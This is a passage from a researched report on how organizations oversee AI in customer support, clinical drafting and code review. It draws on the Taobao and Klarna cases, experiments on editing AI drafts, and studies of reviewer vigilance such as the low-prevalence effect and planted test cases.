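| Customer rating (1 to 5) | −0.412 | +0.091 | No clear change |
| Repeat contact within seven days | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |

The figures for all chats hide a large drop in ratings on the eligible ones.

The result for repeat contacts is also less reassuring than it looks. On eligible chats, the plausible range for the change runs from a decrease of about half a percentage point to an increase of five points. When Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis by the hour instead of by the day, they found a statistically significant increase of 2.5 points.

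A shorter chat also doesn't measure the labor saved. Workers took over 65% of the AI's chats and then had about five exchanges with the customer. That averages about 3.5 human exchanges across all the AI's chats, compared with 7.2 exchanges in the average Taobao chat. If eligible chats would otherwise have been average in length, the AI saved about half of the exchanges on 6% of the chats, or 3% of the total, before counting the time workers spent watching it.

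Alibaba had built the system only three months earlier, and language models have improved greatly since. A current model would probably need fewer technical escalations. Higher customer ratings are less certain, because ratings also fell on chats that the AI finished without help.

### Results by type of escalation

The random assignment shows the effect of introducing the AI but not which escalations went well. To study the escalations, Wang and colleagues paired 11,069 of the AI's chats with chats that a worker in the other group had handled from the start. They matched the chats on the type of problem, the tone and urgency of the customer's first message, and the records of the customer and the worker.

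| How the AI's chat ended | Share | Duration | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical escalation | 44% | +21% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Emotional escalation | 9% | +50% | +6 points | −0.93 |
| Worker stepped in first | 12% | +10% | −3 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| AI finished alone | 35% | −48% | No clear change | −0.86 |

The paper estimates changes in the logarithm of duration and reads them directly as percentages. That works for small changes but would put the last row at −65%, so the table gives exact conversions. (The 16.8% in the experiment becomes 15.5%.)

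The emotional escalations have attracted the most attention. In Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle*, Lauren Lu, one of the researchers, calls the failure of human takeovers in these chats the paper's key finding. But these escalations were rare and, weighted by the number of chats, account for less than a fifth of the total loss in ratings. About two-thirds comes from chats in which nobody took over, which a better handoff would not improve. Customers in those chats were no more likely to come back with the same problem, so Wang and colleagues suspect that they disliked how the AI communicated.

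The table also gives a rough test of which chats the AI should attempt. The AI shortens a chat by 48% when it succeeds and lengthens it by 21% when the chat ends in a technical escalation. If all failures were of that kind, the AI would have to finish more than about 30% of its chats alone to save customers time overall. The paper's breakdown by type of problem implies that it finished about 46% of payment chats but only 8% of after-sales chats. Sending after-sales problems straight to a person would have spared many customers a wasted attempt.

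### Why late rescues went worst

Customers in the emotional escalations started out about as calm as those in the technical ones. On a scale from 1 (neutral) to 5, their first messages averaged 1.73 for negative sentiment, compared with 1.84 in the technical escalations. Their frustration built up during the chat, and the algorithm reacted late. Judging by the averages, customers had roughly seven exchanges with the AI before an emotional takeover and three before a technical one.

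Workers put in somewhat less effort after an emotional escalation, sending 8.9 messages compared with 10.0 after a technical one. A language model rated their messages as less proactive and less likely to offer a specific solution, though equally empathetic. Wang and colleagues suggest the cause is learned helplessness, in which people stop trying when they expect their efforts to fail. But the difference of about one message is small, and it may arise because angry customers end conversations sooner.

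The matching can't show how much of the damage the AI caused. It pairs chats by how they began, but the emotional group includes only chats where the customer later became upset, and some of those customers would have become upset with a person too. Workers may also have stepped in early mainly when they thought they could probably solve the problem, which would make early intervention look more effective than it is.

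If lateness does explain the six extra repeat contacts per 100 chats, an earlier trigger would be worth some false alarms. At the prices used for the threshold rules (50 per error and 2 per review), those contacts cost 3 per chat, so the department would break even at three unneeded takeovers for every two late ones it prevented.

### Dedicated supervisors or mixed roles

All the Taobao workers with AI both supervised it and handled chats of their own. Their own chats improved slightly. While each one was open, they switched away from it less often and spent about six seconds less on other chats, out of an average of three and a half minutes. They had as many chats open as before, but the AI did some of the work in the eligible ones.

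Pay may have contributed. Workers received a quality bonus on their other chats, but for eligible chats they were paid by volume, whether the AI or a person finished them. This gave workers a reason to focus on their own customers and little financial reason to step in early. Pay doesn't explain why takeovers went worse in emotional chats than in technical ones, because the same rule applied to both.

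A department could instead assign supervision to a dedicated team. Specialists might notice a deteriorating chat sooner, but they would deal all day with customers the AI had already failed. At Taobao's rates, a worker with 100 mixed chats a day would take over an emotional escalation about every other day, while a supervisor who took over 60 chats a day would get about eight such escalations a day. Lu told Tuck School of Business that such workers should have additional training, incentives and recognition. Specialists could also lose touch with ordinary customer problems, and the remaining workers would no longer have the AI handling part of their load.

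The experiment did not test a dedicated team, so the argument for one is based on the importance of timing. A department can address timing more directly by improving the emotional trigger and paying for successful rescues. It could try both with mixed roles before reorganizing its staff.

### When customers give up

Support departments often judge an AI by its containment rate, the share of its chats that end without a person. They may also report a resolution rate, the share of problems solved, but some count a problem as solved whenever the customer doesn't ask for a person. Both figures can rise when service gets worse. In an invented example, a company makes the button for reaching a person harder to find:

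| Of 1,000 customers | Button easy to find | Button hard to find |
|---|---|---|
| AI solves the problem | 500 | 520 |
| Customer gives up on the AI | 100 | 280 |
| AI hands over to a person | 400 | 200 |
| Person solves the problem | 320 | 160 |
| **Containment rate** | **60%** | **80%** |
| **Total problems solved** | **820** | **680** |

Containment rises by 20 points, but 140 fewer customers get help. If the company counts every contained chat as resolved, its resolution rate rises too.

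Repeat contacts reveal part of the problem. If half of the customers with unsolved problems come back within a week, repeat contacts rise from 90 to 160. The company has to count them across chat, phone and email, and compare the rate with that of chats that people handled. At Taobao, 43% of all chats led to another contact about the same issue, so a high rate doesn't by itself mean the AI is failing.

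Abandonment after handoff detects a different failure, in which customers ask for a person but leave before one replies. *The Co-Production of Service* (2020), a study of text-based support, notes that customers can leave a queue silently. Software may still show them as waiting, or close the chat as finished. This measure wouldn't detect the hidden button, because customers who don't find the button don't join the queue.

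Customer ratings are more useful when the company separates them by path: AI alone, AI followed by a person, and a person from the start. Each path handles different cases, so a low rating after a handoff may be due to a hard problem or the AI's failed attempt rather than the worker who took over. A company can make a fair comparison by sending a small random share of eligible customers straight to a person. Most customers also don't leave ratings; only 17% of Taobao's chats received one.

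Some customers neither return nor leave a rating. The company can find them by sampling chats that ended with the AI and checking its own records, for instance to see whether a promised refund arrived. Other customers may get their answer elsewhere. Gartner (2026), a research and advisory firm, found that customers were about three times as likely to use an outside AI tool such as ChatGPT as the company's own chatbot in their latest service interaction.

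### Klarna keeps the AI and brings back people

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, became the best-known example of AI in customer support. In February 2024 it announced that its AI assistant was handling two-thirds of its support chats and doing the work of 700 full-time employees. Fortune (2024) reported that conversations took two minutes instead of 11 and that repeat inquiries had fallen by 25%. The company had stopped hiring, and its staff shrank from 5,000 to 3,800, according to The Star's *Europe's AI poster child Klarna taps the brakes on chatbots* (2025).

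In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that the company had given too much weight to cost and ended up with "lower quality." PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* describes a pilot in which remote workers log in when they want to work, and quotes the promise that there will "be always a human if you want."

Klarna's figures suggest that its use of AI grew, although some accounts, including the one from Tuck School of Business, say the company scaled it down. In the month of the announcement, the assistant was still handling two-thirds of inquiries, a spokesperson told CX Dive. Later that year, Siemiatkowski said the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time agents, up from 700 at the start of the year, and had saved $60 million, according to CX Dive (2025). The growth may be smaller than these figures suggest, because Klarna's filing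 for its stock market listing had already given a figure of more than 800, according to The Information.

According to the same filing, the assistant saved $39 million in 2024. Klarna's costs for customer service and operations fell by $37 million that year, from $240 million to $203 million. But they had fallen by $47 million the year before, as the newsletter Fintech Takes points out, and the assistant did not launch until February 2024. In the second quarter of 2025, these costs were $48 million, up from $47 million a year earlier, according to Klarna's *Second Quarter 2025 Results* (2025). The value of purchases through Klarna grew by 25% over the same period, so the cost per dollar of purchases fell by about 18%. This drop is consistent with savings from AI, but other changes may also have contributed.

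There is less evidence on quality. In May 2025 the spokesperson cited an 82% improvement in response times and a 25% drop in repeat issues. Both figures match those from the launch, when response times fell from 11 minutes to two, so they reveal little about the 15 months in between. They also don't contradict Siemiatkowski's admission, since ratings can fall without a clear change in repeat contacts, as they did at Taobao.

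Klarna's *Annual Report 2025* says its assistant is now available around the clock in more than 25 markets. If it can't solve a problem, customers can ask for a person in the chat or request a callback. After a phone call or chat, Klarna surveys customers on whether it solved their problem and how satisfied they were. This is better than assuming a chat succeeded because it never reached a person, provided that customers who gave up also receive the survey and answer it.

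Klarna's promise of a person matches what customers say they want. Gartner surveyed 3,566 customers in February and March 2026, and 87% called it essential that companies using generative AI offer access to a person. Half said generative AI makes service easier. Those unwilling to use it most often said that being able to switch to a person might change their minds. A survey can't show how many customers would switch, so a company has to estimate its staffing needs from its own handoffs.

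Eric Keller, an analyst at Gartner, advises against making AI a mandatory first step for every issue. Keller says the AI should collect information but attempt a solution only when its confidence is high. Under that rule, Taobao's AI could still have asked after-sales customers for their order numbers, but it would have left most of their problems to a worker.

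## Having people edit what the AI drafts

A support department that doesn't want an AI talking to customers directly can have it draft replies for its workers, who send, edit or ignore them. Doctors use the same arrangement to answer patients' messages and write up visits, and programmers use it to write code.

Editing is harder than choosing between two answers because the editor has to notice what is missing from a draft as well as what is wrong in it. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux who wrote to her clinic about constant nausea. The AI's draft suggested that the medication might require some adjustment in her diet. A physician replaced this with a question about whether she could be pregnant. An editor who only checked whether the draft's statements were true might have sent it.

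Good prose makes both kinds of error easier to miss. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a small test in which GPT's replies to patients scored higher than doctors' for empathy and readability, but not significantly higher for accuracy. Invented legal citations also look just like real ones, and courts have sanctioned lawyers for filing them unchecked.

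### When a draft saves time

Let $w$ be the time it takes to write a reply from scratch, $r$ the time to read a draft, $e$ the time to correct one, and $d$ the share of drafts that the editor throws away. She reads every draft, corrects the ones she keeps, and writes the other replies herself. Drafting saves time when

$$r + (1-d)\,e + d\,w < w, \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{r}{1-d} + e < w$$

Suppose writing takes 5 minutes, reading 1 and correcting 2:

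| Drafts thrown away | Minutes per reply | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | −40% |
| 20% | 3.6 | −28% |
| 50% | 4.5 | −10% |
| 67% | 5.0 | None |
| 80% | 5.4 | +8% |

Better drafts reduce $d$ and $e$, but somebody still has to read them. Even if every draft were perfect, each reply would still take a minute, so the work could go at most five times as fast. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) calculates this ceiling for GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks. With GPT-5, review time alone limits the speedup to 3.6 times. OpenAI's announcement said that frontier models could do the tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts, but the accompanying paper puts GPT-5's speedup at 1.12 to 1.39 times once an expert reviews each output and redoes the failures.

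### The cost of errors that get through

An editor can always save more time by checking less. Lijo imagines two analysts who each receive an AI draft of a brief that would take 90 minutes to write by hand. One checks it, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft and finishes in six minutes, leaving the wrong figures for somebody to deal with later.

Lijo compares minutes with errors by dividing the time saved per task by the number of extra errors per task. In the table's second row, AI drafting saves 1.4 minutes per reply. If it also lets through one extra error per 100 replies, drafting is worthwhile only when fixing an error takes less than 140 minutes.

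Lijo also models how long a sensible editor should check. Suppose a share $q$ of drafts contains an error, and finding an error takes $\kappa$ minutes on average. After $V$ minutes of checking, the chance that an error remains is $q e^{-V/\kappa}$. If an error costs $R$ minutes to repair now and $c$ minutes later, the editor should stop when that chance has fallen to

$$q^{\dagger} = \frac{\kappa}{c - R}$$

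With $\kappa$ = 5, $R$ = 10 and $c$ = 600, this is about 0.85%. The editor should check each draft for about 18 minutes if the AI makes an error in 30% of drafts, and for about nine minutes if it makes one in 5%. In both cases, about 0.85% of the finished texts contain an error. A more accurate AI therefore saves her time but doesn't lower this rate until its own error rate falls below 0.85%. Making errors easier to find reduces $\kappa$, which lowers the rate immediately.

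Lijo also concludes that an editor who trusts the AI too much will tend to finish sooner and let more errors through. Unlike the exact figures, this conclusion doesn't depend on how the chance of finding an error grows with time. Lijo tested it with AI reviewers that checked nine figures per brief against company filings. When the prompt understated the drafter's error rate by a factor of ten, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures and passed a wrong one in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when the prompt gave the true rate. People may respond less sharply than the AI reviewers did.

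### Suggested replies in customer support

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) is the best-known study of suggested replies. It follows 5,172 support workers at a large software company, which gave some of them an AI assistant at different times. Those workers resolved 15% more problems per hour with the assistant. Their chats per hour also rose by about 15%. Chats became 8.5% shorter, which would account for a rise of only about 9%, so workers also seem to have handled more chats at once.

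With the AI, the least skilled fifth of workers resolved 36% more problems per hour, while the most skilled workers saw a small gain in speed and a small loss in quality. Workers with two months' experience who used the AI did as well as those with more than six months' experience who didn't. Workers followed only 35% of the suggestions on average, so they weren't just copying. They also kept part of their gains when the software was down, which suggests they had learned from it, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue.

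*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial at Alibaba with 5,940 first-year workers. About half received an AI-suggested diagnosis and solution for each customer's problem. These workers used the suggestions in 21.5% of chats, and sent them unedited about three times as often as they edited them. Access to the AI cut the time taken to identify the problem by 7.9% but shortened whole chats by only 1.1%. Identifying the problem takes about 36 seconds of an average chat of nearly eight minutes, so even an instant diagnosis would shorten the chat by less than a tenth.

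Customer ratings rose by 0.04 points on a five-point scale, and repeat contacts didn't change. In the other Alibaba experiment, where the AI answered customers itself, ratings on its chats fell by 0.41. The two experiments covered different problems, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The average gain was small, but ratings rose by 0.81 points for the lowest-rated fifth of workers and fell by 0.28 for the highest-rated fifth. Part of this may be a statistical rebound, because workers with unusually low ratings one month tend to do better the next without any help. The estimated gain for the lowest-rated fifth is almost the same as their raw month-to-month change (0.80), which is a reason for caution. But the loss among the best workers fits the earlier study, and their customers also came back slightly more often. Ni and colleagues suspect that the AI disrupted these workers' routine.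 When the workers used it, they spent longer in other chats and replied more slowly later in a chat.

AI suggestions can also make replies too fast. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent* describes a year-long randomized experiment by Zhang and Narayandas with 138 workers and more than 250,000 conversations. With suggestions, workers replied 22% faster, and their messages scored higher for empathy and information. For a brand-new worker, the estimated reduction in reply time was 70%. But customers who had first dealt with an unhelpful chatbot suspected they were still talking to a machine when the worker replied very quickly. In these chats, slower replies improved the customers' mood. Suggestions also did little for people complaining again about the same problem, such as repeated delivery failures, because better wording doesn't fix the problem.

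### Replies to patients

Doctors have gained less from drafts than new support workers have. In a New York University study, drafts saved about 20 seconds per reply, according to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. In trials with real patients, clinicians used few of the drafts and had to edit nearly all of those they used. The drafts were generally longer than clinicians' own replies. Measured time savings were inconsistent, but many clinicians felt less burdened.

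Even if doctors use few of the drafts, drafting doesn't have to waste time as it does in the last row of the table, because they can dismiss a useless draft without reading all of it. If they throw away 80% of drafts after ten seconds each, they save 16 seconds per reply in the example, close to the New York figure. An organization can increase the saving by making bad drafts easy to recognize, for instance by keeping all drafts short.

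The Dartmouth team compared AI drafts with doctors' real replies, using 146,000 conversations from a rural health system. The drafts were often too long, left out follow-up questions, and contained irrelevant or inaccurate medical details. Adapting the AI to each doctor's writing style reduced editing by 26%, but the team hasn't yet measured how much time this saves. Tim Burdick, a family doctor on the team, says colleagues save about 25% of their time on shorter messages. He guesses that a draft doesn't help much unless doctors change less than 30% of it.

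None of these figures measures how many errors doctors miss. Biro and colleagues tested this in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025). They had 20 primary care doctors answer 18 simulated patient messages using AI drafts, four of which contained planted errors. On average, the doctors missed about two-thirds of the errors, and only one doctor caught all four. Depending on the draft, 35% to 45% of the doctors sent the faulty text unedited. So in roughly a quarter of cases, a doctor edited the draft but left the error in. A clinic that assumed every edited draft had been checked would miss these errors.

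No real patients were at risk in the simulation, and the doctors might also have made mistakes if they had written every reply from scratch. But clinicians report incomplete checking in their everyday work too. In the survey *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, they said they verified about 70% of AI-drafted content on average. Those who trusted the AI more checked less, while those who had seen it make errors checked more. Some may have skimmed only the passages they had good reason to think were safe.

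### Notes of visits

Software often called an AI scribe records a patient's visit and drafts a note for the doctor to edit. The doctor can compare the draft with her memory of the conversation, so she is more likely to notice an omission than when she answers a message from a patient she hasn't just seen.

Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, randomly assigned 238 physicians at the University of California, Los Angeles, to use Nabla's AI scribe, Microsoft's, or their usual routine. Nabla saved 23 seconds per note compared with the usual routine, or less than eight minutes a day for a doctor with 20 visits. Microsoft's scribe saved five seconds per note, which could be due to chance, according to EMARKETER's *AI scribes raise ROI questions after minimal time saved in study*. UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*,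 which AI drafted and people edited, cautions that the trial covered a single medical center over a short period.

Another randomized trial found that an AI scribe saved more time. Clinicians received the scribe in stages, and those still waiting served as the comparison group. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that clinicians using the scribe spent about 22 minutes (0.36 hours) less per day on documentation, with no loss of note quality, and felt less exhausted by their work.

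Doctors estimate that AI scribes save them much more time than computer logs show. In the pilot described in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, most users reported saving hours per week outside clinic time. The logs showed a reduction in note-writing time of 13.6 minutes per day, or a little over an hour in a five-day week, and only for the heavier users. Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* compares more than 1,800 scribe users with 6,770 other clinicians and suggests that such modest savings are unlikely to explain the drop in burnout seen in earlier studies. Perhaps a visit is less tiring when the doctor doesn't have to type. That would be worth paying for, but a clinic shouldn't count on it to give doctors time for more patients.

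Being at the visit helps a physician check the AI's draft, but this advantage also has limits. *Implementation Evaluation of an AI Scribing Tool in the Ambulatory Setting* describes a physician who assumed the AI scribe's notes were accurate even for visits in languages the physician didn't speak. Other doctors in the same study checked their notes so thoroughly that they lost much of the time the tool had saved them.

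### Code that people review

In software, one person often edits the AI's draft and another reviews the result, so saving the first person time can create more work for the second. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows 802 developers at a company that decided in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before they go into the product. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44 a month, up from 21 in early 2025.

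Because the number of active developers also grew, the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests to review but only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The typical change was also longer, at 61 lines instead of 35. The company coped mainly by moving review to software:

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI | 19% | 84% |
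| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |

Because the total number of pull requests tripled, the counts rose more than these percentages did. The number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold, and the number without a written human comment rose roughly fourfold.

The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But developers only reverse a change if somebody notices a problem, and He and colleagues acknowledge that this measure misses many defects, as well as code that works but is hard to maintain. The company was also unusually well placed to benefit from AI, because it had unlimited budgets for AI tools and many new code repositories. In its older repositories, developers who adopted AI showed no clear gain.

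More code also doesn't mean proportionally more finished software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. Three generations of AI tools together raised coding activity by 180%, but developers started only 50% more projects and published 30% more releases, as MIT Sloan reports. In app stores, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total app usage did not increase.

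Demirer and colleagues explain this by weak links: a release also needs human work, such as review, and that work limits the total. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A standard formula with this elasticity shows how tight the limit can be:

$$\text{releases} = \left(a\,C^{-3} + (1-a)\,H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

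Here $C$ is code, $H$ is human effort, $a$ is the weight on code, and everything starts at 1. If 2.8 times as much code gives 30% more releases, $a$ is about 0.57. With the same human effort, unlimited code would then give only about 33% more releases than at the start. The model is a simplification, but it suggests that a company in this position should spend its next dollar on review and testing rather than on faster drafting.

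### Helping editors find the errors

Among the available remedies, links to sources have fairly good evidence behind them. In the fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues, quotations and search results made raters more accurate, at least until the raters had more practice. Links also shorten the search for an error, and in Lijo's model a shorter search reduces the number of errors that get through. But an editor who follows every link may still miss what the draft leaves out.

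A separate fact check works best when a document contains the right answers. Lijo's AI reviewers caught every wrong figure when they had the company filings and the drafter's error rate. A bank could check the figures in its letters this way, but a clinic has no document that lists what a reply to a worried patient should contain. If the checker is an AI, it may make the same mistakes as the drafter.

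Marking the passages the AI is uncertain about is riskier. Editors may treat everything else as safe, much as Lijo's reviewers nearly stopped checking when they believed errors were rare. The AI also won't mark passages where it is confident but wrong. An organization should plant errors in unmarked passages and see whether its editors still find them before it uses such marks.

The checklist is the only one of these remedies aimed directly at omissions. Before opening the draft, the doctor notes what the reply must include, such as a question to ask or a symptom that should prompt a visit. The case for checklists rests more on reasoning than on trials with edited drafts. If writing the list takes 30 seconds, the saving in the table's second row falls from 1.4 minutes to 0.9, so a clinic might require one only for messages about new symptoms.

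An organization can also limit what the AI drafts. The evidence mostly concerns time and service quality rather than missed errors, but it is specific enough to act on. A clinic could begin with short, routine messages, where Burdick's colleagues save time. It could also have an interpreter or a doctor who speaks the patient's language check the notes from any visit conducted in that language. A support department could turn suggestions on for new workers and let its best workers turn them off.

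## Keeping reviewers attentive and skilled

Reviewers can miss an AI's errors, as doctors did when editing AI-drafted messages to patients, and how an organization sets up review can make this more likely. Reviewers tend to miss more when the AI is rarely wrong, when they have little time per case, and when they no longer practice the whole task themselves.

### Rare targets

People miss a larger share of the things they are searching for when those things are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In a 2005 laboratory experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30% when the share of searches with a target fell from 50% to 1%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

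In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 100 old mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, into a hospital's normal screening workload over nine months, using invented names. This raised the prevalence of cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%, and none of the 14 radiologists reported noticing. Nine months later, six of them read all 100 in a three-hour session. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers during normal work and 12% in the session. Seven of the 15 cancers missed during normal work were found by all six in the session.

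The settings differed in more than prevalence, since the radiologists knew the session was a test. Evans and colleagues argue that the radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic, where the patients seemed real.

One cause is that people who rarely find a target start to demand stronger evidence before they report one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a large shift toward demanding stronger evidence, but no consistent change in people's ability to tell targets from other items. Professionals were not reliably less affected than novices. Small studies reported the largest shifts, which is a sign of publication bias, so the true effect may be smaller.

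More caution should also mean fewer false alarms. The radiologists' false-alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the session, a difference that could be due to chance. By a standard formula, enough extra caution to explain that difference would have raised misses from 12% to only about 17%. The radiologists may also have searched less thoroughly. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people look at fewer objects as targets become rarer.

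Fleck and Mitroff (2007) offered the less worrying explanation that many misses are hasty key presses, which people can correct if they get the chance. But *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) cites evidence that the effect persists in harder searches even when people can correct their responses.

AI can make the cases a reviewer is looking for more common or rarer. In the invented queue, the filter raises their share from 2% to 16%. But someone who checks an AI's answers is looking for its mistakes, which become rarer as the AI improves.

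### Less effort with a better AI

Reviewers may also decide that a good AI isn't worth checking. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* models this choice. Suppose a reviewer will accept up to a 10% risk of error to avoid the effort of checking. She checks every case if the AI has a 15% risk of error on each, but none if the risk falls to 8%. The model assumes that checking always gives the right answer, so the better AI lowers accuracy from 100% to 92%. Her reasoning resembles the organization's own cost rule, except that she makes the effort and may lose little from a mistake.

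To test the idea, Dell’Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each. They had to pick the applicants who were good at math, and the applications came from a skills survey that had measured this. Recruiters worked without AI or with one of three AIs, assigned at random, and knew roughly how accurate theirs was. The results cover the last 32 applications, after a practice phase:

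| | No AI | AI right 75% of the time | AI right 85% of the time | Near-perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |
| Right decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |

The one-point difference between the two imperfect AIs could easily be due to chance, although the experiment is often cited as evidence that people do worse with a better AI. The difference reached borderline significance only on a score that also counted recruiters' confidence. The clearest result is that the weaker AI prompted extra effort, while recruiters with the better AI spent about as long on each application as those without AI.

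Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that recruiters would have been right 85% of the time if they had accepted every answer from the better AI. The instructions also described that AI more favorably, so recruiters may have reacted to the wording rather than the accuracy figure. Collins doubts that the accuracy result would replicate but is more optimistic about the results on time and effort, which fit the MIT experiment, where people spent less time on statements when the AI's confidence was high. The evidence does not justify buying a worse AI to keep people alert.

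### Heavy workloads

A moderator who reviews 120 posts an hour has 30 seconds for each. If that number doubles, she has 15 seconds and may decide before she has read the thread. Accepting the AI's answer is then the quickest way to keep up. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026) illustrates automation bias with a radiologist who sees no AI marks on a mammogram during a busy session, signs it off quickly and misses a small tumor.

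That example is hypothetical, and Conti and colleagues list fatigue and rapid reading as causes of missed findings but don't measure either. In the earlier experiment, pathologists relied more on the AI under time pressure, but the experiment didn't test the effect of a long day.

Making people search for longer doesn't guarantee fewer misses. Chen and Howe cite an experiment in which it did not reduce misses of rare targets in a difficult task.

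### Losing the skill to check

People who always work with AI may get worse at the task without it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied this in colonoscopy, where software can mark possible polyps on the video. They compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centers introduced it. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*. The true drop probably lies between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points. The study had no randomized comparison group, so a change in patients or a seasonal trend could explain some or all of the drop.

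A Norwegian trial found no clear loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
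| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the less experienced doctors did about as well after the AI period as before it. The experienced doctors' results are still compatible with a drop of about five points. AI had not improved their detection, so they may not have relied on it much.

The timing of the measurements also differed. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other colonoscopies when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that doctors may regain any lost skill once they stop using AI, but that wouldn't help a clinic that plans to keep using it.

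Training with AI can also improve doctors' skills. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that doctors who trained with AI did better in later colonoscopies, though the study included only six doctors. All these studies measured how well doctors find polyps, which is related to how well they spot an AI's mistakes but is a different skill.

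### Planted test cases

Airport security uses a remedy called threat image projection. Software adds an image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag and, if the screener spots it, immediately tells her that it was a test. In the United States, screeners with low monthly scores must take more training. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which detection rose in airports that adopted the system compared with those that did not. The performance data are secret, so outsiders can't easily judge which settings work best.

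Becker and colleagues tested the idea on students who searched for two rare letters, T and O. They added 50 planted targets to 150 ordinary searches, and 80% of the planted targets were the same letter. Detection of that letter in the ordinary searches rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. Detection of the other letter rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, a gain that could be due to chance. In another version, detection did not improve for a letter that they never planted. A platform that plants only obvious insults may therefore do little to help moderators find coded threats.

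False alarms did not increase in these simple searches, but Chen and Howe found an increase when they used simulated tumors. They compared ordinary double reading with a single reader who used the time saved to read planted cases, which made up about 42% of her images. Planted cases also led people to find more real targets, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets hardly changed, so Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial.

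Measuring performance takes far fewer planted cases. In the hospital study, each radiologist saw about eight, enough to assess the service but too few to judge any one person. The set should include harmless cases, because otherwise a reviewer can get a perfect score by flagging everything. The software also has to keep planted cases out of real decisions.

Reviewers should be told the right answer to planted cases, especially those they miss. But feedback after every case can backfire when targets are rare. Caruso and colleagues found that the tendency to miss rare targets (the low-prevalence effect) was stronger with such feedback, probably because the feedback mostly confirms that nothing was there.

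### Other remedies

Mixing unflagged cases into the review queue makes sense when most of the AI's flags are right. If 95% are right, a moderator rarely sees a mistake and can get used to confirming every flag. Adding harmless posts, without showing which posts the AI flagged, makes "leave it up" a common answer again. If only 3% of flags are right, the organization should add known violations instead, because extra harmless posts would make violations even rarer.

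This is an inference from prevalence experiments and has not been tested as a rule for AI review. The nearest test is one of seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, bursts of frequent targets with feedback. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, it was the only one that improved detection, and it also raised false alarms. Chen and Howe note that the effect wears off within a few dozen searches.

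Some experimental evidence supports using pay to keep reviewers attentive. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023) reports that people found rare targets faster and more accurately when those targets earned a higher reward than common ones, although prevalence mattered more than reward. Accuracy bonuses may not be enough, however. Dell'Acqua's recruiters could earn up to $20 for accuracy, but those with the better AI still put in no extra effort. Paying only by volume, as Taobao did for AI-eligible chats, gives people even less reason to check. An organization could tie part of reviewers' pay to catching planted cases, with deductions for false alarms.

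None of these experiments tested the following measures in AI review, so they remain recommendations:

- A cap on cases per hour gives reviewers time but doesn't ensure that they use it. It is most useful where the log shows decisions too quick for anyone to have read the case.
- Rotation can interrupt monotonous work. Moving people to a queue where targets are common might work like a burst, but the short-lived effect suggests that they would have to switch often.
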